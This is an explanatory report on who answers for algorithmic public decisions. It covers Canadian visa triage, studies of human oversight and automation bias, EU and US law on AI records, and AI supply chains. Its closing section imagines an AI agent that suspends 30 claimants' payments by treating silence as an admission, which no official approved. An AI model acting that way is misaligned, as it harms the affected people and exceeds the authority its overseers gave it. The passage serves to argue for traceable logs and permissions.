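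The peer review is more informative about the model, which is a decision tree, a sequence of simple tests that a person can follow. The NRC suggested trying more complex models, such as random forests, and IRCC replied that it preferred decision trees because they were easier to explain. Selbst wanted this kind of record, which includes an alternative and the reason for rejecting it. However, the NRC mainly examined the modelling, not how officers made decisions. Nalbandian adds that the NRC is part of the government. The review dates from 2018, so it cannot have tested the model that IRCC introduced in 2022 for the rest of the world. IRCC also warns in its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) that the review does not cover everything in the later directive.

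Applicants on Reddit tried to guess the criteria. The paper's title comes from a post about a friend who applied for a transit visa for a layover of about four hours. He reported having C$1,500, and the officer refused him partly because his finances were insufficient. Others compared waiting times or asked whether a US visa would speed up processing. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth and worried that a second refusal would harm their future chances.

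Das and colleagues conclude that IRCC can explain the system to an auditor, while applicants cannot find out how it judged them. They call this an "epistemic asymmetry" and describe two others. One is "jurisdictional", because people experience the same formal rules differently depending on their nationality and where they apply. The other is "temporal-relational", because a delay that IRCC treats as moderate and reversible can disrupt a wedding, a job or the care of a baby.

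The researchers do not present the posts as representative. People who got their visas quickly had less reason to post, deleted posts were missing, and nobody checked the stories. The posters also could not see how the system had sorted their applications, so a long wait might have been due to triage, a staff shortage or a missing document. The posts are good evidence that applicants can't trace a decision, but they don't show that the triage system treated anyone unfairly.

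Lawyers have the same difficulty. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, Yameena Ansari said that applicants have no formal way to challenge how the system sorted them, and that the records they can obtain don't simply state whether the system played a role. Another lawyer, Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, cited internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each application. If so, many officers can do little more than check a few facts. Both lawyers work with refused clients, so they mostly see cases that went badly. IRCC replied that refused applicants receive written reasons and can ask it to reconsider.

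An applicant can also go to the Federal Court, which held in *Luk v. Canada* (2024) that using algorithms or AI to process applications is not in itself unfair. A challenge is therefore likely to focus on the officer's reasons, even if the applicant really objects to the sorting.

### Can people catch an algorithm's mistakes?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies and proposals. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". Green argues that they all rely on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. An agency can avoid a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by adding someone who approves everything. Giving that person real discretion does not solve the problem either, because people are poor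 at judging when an algorithm is wrong.

People who check algorithms trust them too much in some cases and too little in others. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations of an algorithm's output can persuade people to trust it when it is wrong. Green thinks the problem lies partly in the task itself. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks those staff to check its predictions.

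The evidence about judges is less conclusive than the rest. A judge may know something relevant that the score leaves out, so many overrides do not by themselves show bad judgement. The different treatment of people with the same score is harder to defend.

A low number of overrides is equally hard to interpret. In the invented benefits office, caseworkers cancelled 60 of 1,200 investigations. Suppose that 400 of the 1,200 claims were correct. If all 60 cancellations were of correct claims, the caseworkers caught 15% of the system's mistakes and stopped no justified investigations. If they cancelled investigations at random, about 20 would be of correct claims, so they would have caught about 5% of the mistakes and let about 40 overpayments through. The office would report a cancellation rate of 5% in both cases. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends measuring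 both how often people catch errors and how often they leave correct output alone. None of the assessments or register entries discussed so far contains both figures.

Recent experiments mostly support Green. Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to screen job applicants with and without help from simulated AI. Without AI, or with unbiased AI, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. An employer could truthfully report that a person had made each of these choices.

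Checking an AI system's answers does not always help people catch its errors. In one of the two experiments in *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants knew that an AI system was usually but not always right. After researching its answers online, they became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions. Those who had the extra work of correcting the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions. A manager who requires a written justification for every override might therefore get a better record of decisions but fewer overrides.

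Most of these participants were not officials with years of experience, and nobody's visa depended on their answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. We therefore can't apply a laboratory error rate to visa officers, but a department that relies on human oversight as a safeguard should have some evidence of its own about how well that oversight works.

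Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show that its form of oversight works. The public would have to review and approve this justification before the agency could use the algorithm. This "institutional oversight" would probably be slow, and the public might approve a bad system. But it would make the agency's leaders defend their choice before any caseworker could make a mistake.

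### The moral crumple zone

If oversight fails, the overseer may also get the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technological system, even though the operator had only limited control over it.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought the system had too much water, when it had too little. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which was misleadingly full. Managers had also known for weeks about a recurring blockage and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Elish accepts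 that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to explaining it by their actions alone.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but the safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, and they also criticised Uber's safety procedures. The driver was therefore partly at fault, but Uber had designed the job, which consisted of watching a car that seldom required intervention.

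Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested an innocent man after a false facial recognition match. The companies that supplied the technology and the police chief both blamed the police investigation, which the chief called "sloppy". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have checked the match, but the department's leaders had decided to use the system.

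Canadian visa officers are in a less extreme position. They can approve or refuse an application whatever the software has done, so they make a decision. But they don't choose the triage rules or, presumably, how many files they must finish in a day. The minister's briefing states that officers "remain accountable for outcomes". That is fair if it means they must explain a particular refusal, but not if they must also explain why the system approves one group of applicants quickly and sends another for full review.

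### When oversight works

The best evidence in favour of human oversight comes from the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there see a score for the risk to a child when they decide whether to investigate a report. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

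These were experienced people making real decisions, and they had other information, including the caller's account and the family's records, which probably helped them notice a score that did not fit the case. A mistake that affected every score in the same way, such as a badly chosen target, would have been much harder for them to notice. Oversight of single cases can therefore catch occasional faults quite well and still miss a bad design decision.

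People seem to rely less on wrong advice if they have to make a preliminary decision before they see it. But they like and trust such designs less, according to *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), so managers may be tempted to drop them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarizing earlier research, reports that explanations can reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the whole task alone. A link to the page of a bank statement that contradicts an applicant's claim would meet this condition, but a list of the model's most important variables probably would not.

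Tests also have to continue after launch. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) mentions a study of judges in Kentucky, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their earlier habits. An evaluation in the first month would have been misleading about how they used the tool later. IRCC's daily blind checks were better in this respect, and the department could extend them cheaply. If it also labelled some Tier 2 and 3 files as routine before sending them to officers, it could compare the officers' decisions with those on similar files without that label and measure how much the sorting influences them. It would have to review any affected decisions afterwards so that the test harmed no applicant.

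### The SCHUFA judgment

European law offers another answer by treating an earlier step as the decision. SCHUFA, a large German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that its customers, the lenders, made the decisions. According to the German court that heard her case, banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low.

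In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled (case C-634/21) that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise SCHUFA, the agency that produced the score, could have refused to explain it because SCHUFA had not decided anything, and the lender could not have explained the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

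The judgment partly answers the criticism that the GDPR considers only the final decision, because it makes the credit agency responsible for a decision that a bank employee may have signed. But whether SCHUFA has made a decision now depends on how another company uses the score, and the Court did not say how much a lender must rely on the score to draw on it "strongly". The lender may also choose the score below which it refuses a loan, so identifying SCHUFA does not identify who set that threshold.

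Later the same month, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the judgment to the country's public employment service, which used an algorithm to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work. According to Green, the service had defended the algorithm as a mere "second opinion" for its advisers. An instruction that advisers make the final decision was not enough to settle the matter, and the court sent the case back to examine more closely how far the algorithm's result determined what the advisers did.

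In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on what people can learn about such decisions. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court said the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. Showing how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complicated formula would not. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

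An applicant would learn from such an explanation whether C$1,500 was enough. But Canada's triage system would be a difficult case for the SCHUFA test even if EU law applied. Officers who never see the system's analysis can hardly draw strongly on it, although the sorting affects how closely they look at a file. A court would have to decide whether choosing someone for closer scrutiny is a decision with a significant effect. It may well be for an applicant who waits months while others are approved quickly.

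## Who answers when a system comes from several companies?

Canada's immigration department built its visa triage system itself, so there is only one organisation to ask about it. But outside vendors developed 38.1% of the systems in Canada's federal register, and a vendor often depends on suppliers of its own. Each company may document its own part accurately and still leave out a decision that arose between two of them.

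### One system, five organisations

Suppose the invented benefits office replaces its scoring model with a product that reads claimants' letters and bank statements and scores each claim. The product relies on another company's large language model, which runs on a third company's computers. An integrator, a firm that connects bought software to a customer's existing systems, installs the product.

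| Organisation | What it decides | What it knows | What it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data; when to retire old versions | General test results, little about benefit claims | System card; guidance for companies that build on the model |
| Product company | Instructions to the model; default threshold | Results on sample claims | Technical documentation; user instructions; release notes |
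| Cloud host | Which models to offer; where data goes | Traffic and faults | Service agreement; security reports |
| Integrator | Which files the product reads; what a flag triggers | The office's case system | Design specification; test report |
| Benefits office | Goal; purchase; whether to keep the default threshold | Investigations, complaints and appeals | Impact assessment; register entry |

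At first the threshold is 0.7 and the product flags 500 of 10,000 claims. Then the developer retires the model version the product uses, and the product company switches to the next one. The new version gives slightly higher scores, so the product now flags 800 claims at the same threshold. The developer's system card describes a better model, the release notes mention an upgrade, and the office's register entry is still correct. The 300 extra investigations come from using a new model with an old threshold. The product company decided to switch without rechecking the threshold, and the office accepted the switch, but none of the usual documents has a place to record either decision.

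*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a 2026 paper on accountability in the AI supply chain, describes in general terms how this kind of risk can arise from interactions between several companies' technologies and may therefore become visible only when someone uses the system.

Responsibility for the default threshold is also hard to assign. The product company can say that the office was free to change it, and the office can reply that it used the recommended setting. The integrator can also change the meaning of a flag. The product company may intend it as a suggestion to look at a claim again, while the integrator connects it to an existing function that suspends payments. The integrator's specification would show this, but the public rarely sees such specifications.

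### The accountability horizon

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that arrangements like this make the problem of many hands harder. A company could once buy a software component and build it into a finished product. Now the supplier often keeps the component on its own computers, sells access to it, and can change it at any time. Several organisations therefore control parts of a working system, and typically none controls all of it.

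Each organisation usually knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but little beyond that. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the "accountability horizon". The developer doesn't know how distant customers will use a model, and those customers don't know how the developer trained and tested it. A good risk assessment needs both kinds of knowledge. In many cases nobody has both, so Cobbe and colleagues conclude that risk management is arguably the wrong approach for these systems.

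The companies involved sometimes vary from case to case. One company's service might detect a face in a video and send the image to a second company's service to identify the person, and the result might go to a third company's alarm system. If the first service finds no face, the other two are not used.

This argument is strongest for online services that sell to almost anyone on standard terms. It is weaker when a public agency spends months negotiating a purchase and can ask questions before it signs. Suppliers are also partly responsible for how little of the chain they can see. Cobbe and colleagues point out that large providers reserve the right to change or withdraw a service while disclaiming liability for what customers do with it. A supplier that can cut off a customer has some control over how that customer uses the service, whatever the contract says about responsibility. Suppliers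 would learn more if they checked customers' identities and purposes, as banks do, but only about the next step or two in the chain.

Researchers have begun to map the connections between these companies using public sources. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched the web for news articles, press releases and company blogs about 36 model developers, then used a language model to extract the relationships described. From more than 13,000 documents, they identified about 9,700 organisations and recorded who supplies, finances or owns whom. An investigator could use this map to discover that a vendor relies on a particular developer. However, it omits private deals and is most complete around the large developers, so a small integrator working for a benefits office might well be missing. It also does not cover the people within these organisations.

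### Developers who look elsewhere in the chain

People inside these companies could supply some of the missing information, but they may not think it is their job. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who worked on AI at companies, at universities and on open-source projects. Most acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they tended to see preventing it as a task for someone earlier or later in the chain.

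One interviewee, who worked on general methods, compared himself to someone who makes the equipment for making pipes. A customer might turn a pipe into a gun barrel, but, he said, "I didn't make the gun." Another had assembled a translation system from existing components. He did not take full responsibility for the framework he had built on, and thought that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". A third, closer to the customers, built virtual reality software for the defence industry. He was glad that programme managers dealt with users so he didn't have to.

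Widder and Nafus noticed that interviewees often used the passive voice to describe choices they could have made differently. The translation engineer, for example, said "the data input was taken from official available sources". An auditor who found that sentence in a company's documentation would not learn who had chosen the data.

Companies often gave ethics or privacy assessment forms to people who couldn't answer them. An engineer filling in a privacy questionnaire found questions about storage that only the IT department could answer. A researcher who talked to customers thought he might have been better placed to complete an ethics assessment than the engineers who usually did, but it wasn't his role. A manager could remove both of these small obstacles by asking the right people to complete the form together.

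Some developers did influence how others used their work. A client asked one team for a system to track garment workers on video. The engineer who watched the footage saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and worried that the system would penalise them for taking breaks. The team kept the project at low priority until the client gave up. The decision had real consequences, but the client may have seen only a slow supplier, and an audit of finished products would never have found it.

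The interviews can't show how common these attitudes are, because Widder and Nafus recruited partly through their own contacts and interviewees' recommendations. They also did the interviews before ChatGPT brought many more companies into these chains. Still, a supplier could plausibly offer the excuses they heard. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of who bears the harm when supply chains fail, also describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which poor records let each company redirect blame to another.

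### Providers and deployers in European law

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties in advance to the companies that provide and deploy AI systems. A "provider" is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The provider of a high-risk system must test it, manage its risks, document the main design choices and the reasons for them, and give deployers instructions for use. The deployer must follow those instructions, monitor the system, and assign human oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

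The deployer receives the instructions, while the provider records the reasons for the design in a file it keeps for regulators. Yet people affected by a decision will usually approach the deployer. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 22*, a law firm's guide for employers, points out that a rejected job applicant may be entitled under Article 86 of the Act to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An employer could explain how its recruiters used a score, but might have to ask the vendor why the score was low.

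According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer can also become a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The benefits office would become a provider if it used a general document-summarising tool to decide who was eligible for a benefit. If it commissioned a system and ran it under its own name, it would be a provider from the start.

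Lowering the threshold would probably not make the office a provider. A modification is "substantial" only if the provider had not planned for it when checking that the system complied with the Act, and if the modification affects that compliance or changes the system's purpose. If the instructions allowed any threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, lowering it from 0.7 to 0.6 would be ordinary use. The office could then more than double its investigations without taking on the provider's duty to document design choices.

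Cobbe and colleagues criticised the draft Act because a customer that repurposed a system could inherit duties only its original developer was able to fulfil. The final version partly fixes this by requiring the original provider to cooperate with the new one and hand over the necessary information, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A supplier can therefore add one sentence to its terms, and a customer that ignores it will have the duties but no right to the information.

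Responsibility can also be unclear when a company changes a general-purpose model. The company becomes the provider of the new version only if the change is large enough. For smaller changes, according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines make clear who must ensure that the changed model complies, so the documentation may not get updated. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on responsibility along the chain for high-risk systems, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

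### Mobley v. Workday

American courts are deciding whether a vendor can be held liable for its customers' decisions. Workday sells software that employers use to manage job applications. In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers that had rejected him, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. He said one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

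The court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court allowed the argument that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting and advancing candidates. In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin also let claims under California law continue. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that under that law an agent is directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf, whether or not the employer is liable.

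These rulings only allowed the claims to proceed. In May 2025 the judge had provisionally allowed applicants to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 did. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked her to break up that group and refuse permission for wider class actions. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

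Workday's case depends on where in the chain the decisions were made. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. They object to three features, which compare applications with a vacancy or suggest past applicants to recruiters. Workday says two different companies built these features, each employer switches them on and configures them, and recruiters decide whom to reject. It therefore argues that a court could only judge job by job whether Workday acted as an agent.

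Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined the age claim. Of the roughly 600 employers in the plaintiffs' declarations, 112 had enabled a challenged feature. The plaintiffs reported rejection or silence both from these employers and from the others. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, since most applicants for most jobs are unsuccessful and only a comparison of rejection rates could reveal an effect. But it does show that applicants need records, because they can't tell from a rejection whether the employer had enabled a feature.

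Somebody designed the scores that recruiters saw, even if Workday is right that the recruiters made the final choices. If the plaintiffs win, Workday will be liable for its part, but the court may never need to find out which employee or supplier chose how a feature compares a CV with a job advertisement.

### Trade secrets and contracts

A contract has already limited what evidence the plaintiffs can get from Workday. On 29 May 2026 the court refused to order the company to hand over its customers' applicant data. The law firm CDF Labor Law (2026) explains that the court found Workday did not control the data, because its standard agreement gives customers ownership. The plaintiffs would presumably have to request it from the hundreds of employers that own it. The court also protected Workday's bias-testing data as confidential between lawyer and client, because the company's lawyers had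 selected the data and used the results, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

Vendors have reasonable arguments for keeping some information private. A competitor could copy a method that took years to develop, and an applicant or fraudster who knew the exact criteria could exploit them. Files may contain another customer's data. A company might test less if it expected every bad result to become evidence against it. Separate audits by each customer could also become a burden. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software, and if one in a hundred audited it each year, it would face more than two audits a week.

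These arguments support confidentiality more than complete silence. A confidentiality agreement would meet several of them, and one independent audit could serve many customers.

A buyer has the most influence before it signs a contract. Canada's directive on automated decisions requires departments that license commercial software to keep the right to examine and test it in an investigation or court case, and to let outsiders audit it. Amsterdam's standard terms for buying algorithms treat information about the choices and assumptions behind a system separately from access to its code, so a supplier can explain why it chose a target or threshold without disclosing the code.

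In the invented office, several clauses would have helped after the model changed:

- A duty to give notice of new model versions would have told the office when to look for a change in scores.
- A right to test updates before they go live would have revealed the 300 extra flags while the office could still adjust the threshold.
- A duty to document design choices would have shown why the product company recommended 0.7.
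- A right to audit would have let the office check the answers.

A contract normally binds only the companies that sign it. The office's rights against the product company would not cover the model developer unless the product company had obtained the same rights from its own supplier and could pass them on. Small buyers will often have to accept standard terms, and asking for stricter terms may raise the price or put off bidders. Even a large agency gains little from an audit right if it has nobody with the time and skill to use it. Claimants are not parties to the contract, so they usually can't enforce it.

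Courts can give agencies a reason to negotiate harder. Houston's school district rated its teachers with a private company's secret formula and could not check the ratings. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go ahead. He reasoned that if the formula's secrecy made fair treatment impossible, the remedy was to stop the district from using it for such decisions, while letting the company keep its secret. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers because of scores they could not verify.

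## What records must exist before a decision can be traced?

A contractual right to inspect a supplier's records is useful only if someone has made them. In Barcelona, for example, nobody had saved the analysts' search keywords. An organisation that wants to trace its decisions has to choose in advance what to record.

### Reviewing the process

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) bases its answer on English administrative law, which courts use to review the decisions of public bodies. Judges usually examine how an official reached a decision rather than whether it was right. For example, they check whether the official took account of everything relevant and whether they improperly left the decision to someone else. Courts can do this even though officials have no general duty to give reasons. Cobbe and colleagues think that if organisations kept records of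 the whole process, courts, regulators and others could review automated decisions in much the same way, mostly without understanding the inside of the model.

One framework divides the process behind an AI decision into four stages with twelve steps. Commissioning covers defining the problem, assessing the impact and buying what the project needs. Model building covers collecting data, preparing it, training the model and testing it. Decision-making covers deployment, use and the consequences of each decision. Investigation covers audits and disclosures, which should also leave records, such as who received which information and when.

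Organisations often fail to record what people decided and did, because the people involved don't realise that anyone will need it. Cobbe and colleagues, like Selbst, want a record of the options that developers rejected. They also insist on records of what staff did when using the system, since everyday practice tends to differ from the written procedure.

Records should be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to whoever will probably ask for an account. Organisations should not record everything, because storage is expensive, personal data can leak, and a reviewer with too much material may never find the important part. But choosing what to record requires an organisation to predict who will question it, and one that would rather avoid questions has a motive to predict very few questioners. A short list of records that almost any investigator would need helps guard against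 this.

| Record | What it should contain | What an investigator can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes and approvals | The proposal, alternatives, objections and the person who approved it | Why the organisation made the choice, and at whose request |
| Versions of data and model | A number and date for each version, and who released it | Whether the system itself had changed |
| Threshold changes | Old and new figures, date, user account and approval | When the change happened and who made it |
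| Logs of inputs and outputs | The data used, the score, the version and the time | What the system did in one case |
| Overrides | What the official changed, and the reason | Whether the official used any judgement |
| Permissions | Who could change, approve or stop what, and between which dates | Who could have acted differently |

### A usable trail

Suppose the invented benefits office, still using its original scoring model, suspends a woman's payments in May, and she wants to know who made the decision. A good trail of records might contain the following entries.

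| Date | Record | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Minutes | Head of the fraud unit proposes a threshold of 0.6; an analyst objects that more innocent claimants will wait for money |
| 10 February | Approval 41 | Head of the fraud unit approves 0.6 after a test in which flagged claims rose from 500 to 1,200 |
| 14 February | Settings log | Analyst's account changes 0.7 to 0.6, citing approval 41 |
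| 14 February | Permissions list | Analysts may change the setting only with the head's approval |
| 12 May | System log | Model version 3, in use since last year, scores the claim 0.64; threshold 0.6; flagged |
| 15 May | Case file | Caseworker lets the investigation continue and gives no reason |
| 15 May | Payment log | Software suspends payments under a procedure that the operations manager approved |

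The claim scored 0.64, so the old threshold would not have triggered an investigation. The model had not changed, which rules out an upgrade as the cause. She can therefore ask the head of the fraud unit why the office flagged her claim, and the caseworker why nobody cancelled the investigation. If her main complaint is that she went without money in the meantime, the operations manager is the person to ask.

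With only the settings log, an investigator would have found the analyst's account and might have blamed the one person who had objected. Cobbe and colleagues warn that incomplete records can mislead investigators about where a problem lies.

The decision can also be traced because the entries refer to one another. The settings log cites the approval, and the system log records the score, version and threshold together. If the system had logged only "flagged", nobody could have shown that the new threshold affected her.

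### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires some of these records for high-risk systems. Under *Article 12*, these systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists which events to log for only one kind of system, and it does not mention thresholds.

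The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The log must at least include the start and end of each use, the database, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. These records are useful, but they need not name whoever decided how close a match had to be. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, police who run such a search on recorded material must also document each use in the police file, and they usually need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority.

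Deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. The same minimum applies to providers' logs, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that publishes the Act online. Providers must keep their documentation until ten years after the system goes on the market or into service (Future of Life Institute's *Article 18*). This documentation includes test reports, which the people responsible must date and sign (European Commission's text of Annex IV).

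The difference in these periods could greatly affect the woman in the example. If her appeal reached a tribunal the following January, eight months after the system scored her claim, the office might already have deleted the log. She could argue that six months was too short for a benefit system with slow appeals, because the period must suit the system's purpose, but winning would not restore the log. She could still learn from the signed test reports who had tested the model, but not how it had treated her claim.

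Organisations have until December 2027 to prepare for the logging rules and impact assessments that apply to the high-risk uses listed in the Act. For AI in certain regulated products, the logging rules start on 2 August 2028, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*.

### When does using AI create a federal record?

American agencies already have a general duty to document their decisions. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, issued in August 2026, explains how that duty applies to prompts, answers, logs and software. Whether such material becomes a federal record depends on what people do with it, because using AI does not in itself create one.

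A prompt to an AI system or its answer is probably a record if officials save it in an agency system and use it for official business. It is also more likely to be a record if they rely on it in a decision or share it with colleagues. It is probably not a record if the employee never uses it or keeps it only as a personal reminder. In one of the guidance's examples, an employee asks an AI system some preliminary questions for a white paper, then changes topic and uses none of the answers, so she doesn't have to keep them.

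If an agency logs everything its staff do with AI, the log is not a record merely because the AI system retained it. It can become one later, for example if the security department captures part of it to investigate an employee. But agencies may dispose of non-records without the Archives' approval, so the log may be gone before anyone knows there is something to investigate.

Even material that counts as a record may not last long. If it is only a step towards a later document, the agency can destroy it once that document exists. A caseworker's prompts for a refusal letter might fall into this category. The agency would keep the letter, but a claimant could not find out whether the caseworker had asked the AI system to weigh the evidence or only to correct the grammar.

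Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, object that agencies that fail to create records of their dealings with AI "effectively insulate their decisionmaking from oversight". Record-keeping rules are weak where they depend on whether an official relied on the AI's answer. Suppose an official asks a chatbot whether to lower a threshold, reads the answer, closes the window and lowers the threshold. The official should have kept the answer if it influenced the decision, but only the official knows whether it did, and deleting the answer removes evidence that could contradict the official's account.

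One argument for the guidance is that it treats AI like other office tools. Agencies have never had to keep rough notes that nobody circulated or relied on, and a discarded query is much the same. Another argument is the volume of prompts. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports that government AI deals had over 3.4 million users in May. If each user typed five prompts a week, agencies would accumulate over 17 million a week, most of no interest to anyone.

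Under National Archives guidance, each agency is primarily responsible for deciding what it needs to keep, so it can require staff to keep only some AI prompts. The National Archives gives the example of an agency that requires staff who answer freedom of information requests to save the prompts they used to search for documents. A benefits agency could adopt the same rule for prompts about a named claimant and let staff discard the rest. Some states are stricter. In North Carolina, retention rules cover prompts and AI-generated records, according to the UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act*, although a retention schedule may still allow officials to destroy them.

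### Accountability capture

Requiring more records can also change the behaviour they are supposed to document. In the 1990s, Philip Agre argued that organisations rearrange work so that computers can track it. An organisation first breaks an activity into units that a computer can record. Staff must then work in those units, and they begin to act with the record in mind. In *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) adapt Agre's idea, using the title phrase for the same process when its purpose is to hold an organisation to account.

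Some employers count how often staff enter the office. Some employees respond by "coffee badging", which means tapping their card at the door and leaving soon afterwards. The records of these taps are accurate, but they are misleading as a measure of attendance. Amazon then reportedly required visits to last at least two hours.

To look for such effects, the researchers recruited 400 people with software experience through an online platform and surveyed the first 100 who said they had worked with or managed algorithmic systems. The respondents lived in 21 countries, and most had been in their role for five years or less. They answered questions about what their organisations recorded, why, on whose advice, and what had changed as a result.

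| Answer | Share of the 100 respondents |
|---|---|
| The organisation records information about its system automatically | 87% |
| It also keeps some records by hand | 47% |
| It uses records to monitor or improve the system | 74% |
| It uses records to monitor or improve staff performance | 47% |
| It keeps records to comply with laws or regulations | 31% |
| Record-keeping changed the organisation | 58% |
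| Employees changed their behaviour | 22% |
| Employees tried to resist or evade record-keeping | 23% |

Of the 58 people who reported a change in their organisation, 50 thought it was positive. Some said colleagues had become more careful or took documentation more seriously. Others described staff who became depressed or less active, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". The most worrying answer for an auditor came from a respondent who had seen people alter large amounts of data to meet their targets and change it back after the audit.

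The survey shows that these things happen, but its percentages are rough. Each respondent described a whole organisation from one position in it, often a junior one, and nobody checked the answers. The survey also had no comparison group, so it could not separate the effects of record-keeping from the effects of other changes, such as a new manager.

If managers at a benefits office use override records to rank caseworkers, caseworkers may stop overriding the system or paste in the same reason every time, which would make the records useless for tracing. The office could promise not to use the records for appraisals. It could also rely on automatic logs wherever possible and require written reasons only from the few people who set thresholds and procedures, because they make far fewer decisions and each one affects many more claimants.

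### AI agents

An AI agent is a system that receives a goal and chooses and carries out many of the steps itself, such as reading files, sending messages or running programs. Suppose the office tells an agent to clear 200 old overpayment cases by Friday. The agent writes to the claimants, treats silence as an admission and suspends 30 people's payments. No official chose to count silence as an admission, and perhaps none knew the agent was doing so.

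An activity log lists the agent's actions with their times, so the office can find when the agent began to treat silence as an admission. An agent identifier is a label that distinguishes one running agent from another and can link it to the account or company that operates it. If the office runs ten agents, the identifier shows which one suspended a payment. A bank that receives a request from an agent could also use the identifier to find out whom to contact.

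However, an identifier may lead only to a shared account, and a log that starts with the agent's first action won't show who set the Friday deadline or who, perhaps in another department, allowed the agent to suspend payments without approval. The office needs a record of the goal as originally written, the person who wrote it, each permission and the person who granted it. If one agent can pass work to another, the log must also cover each handover, or the office won't be able to trace the work back past the last agent.

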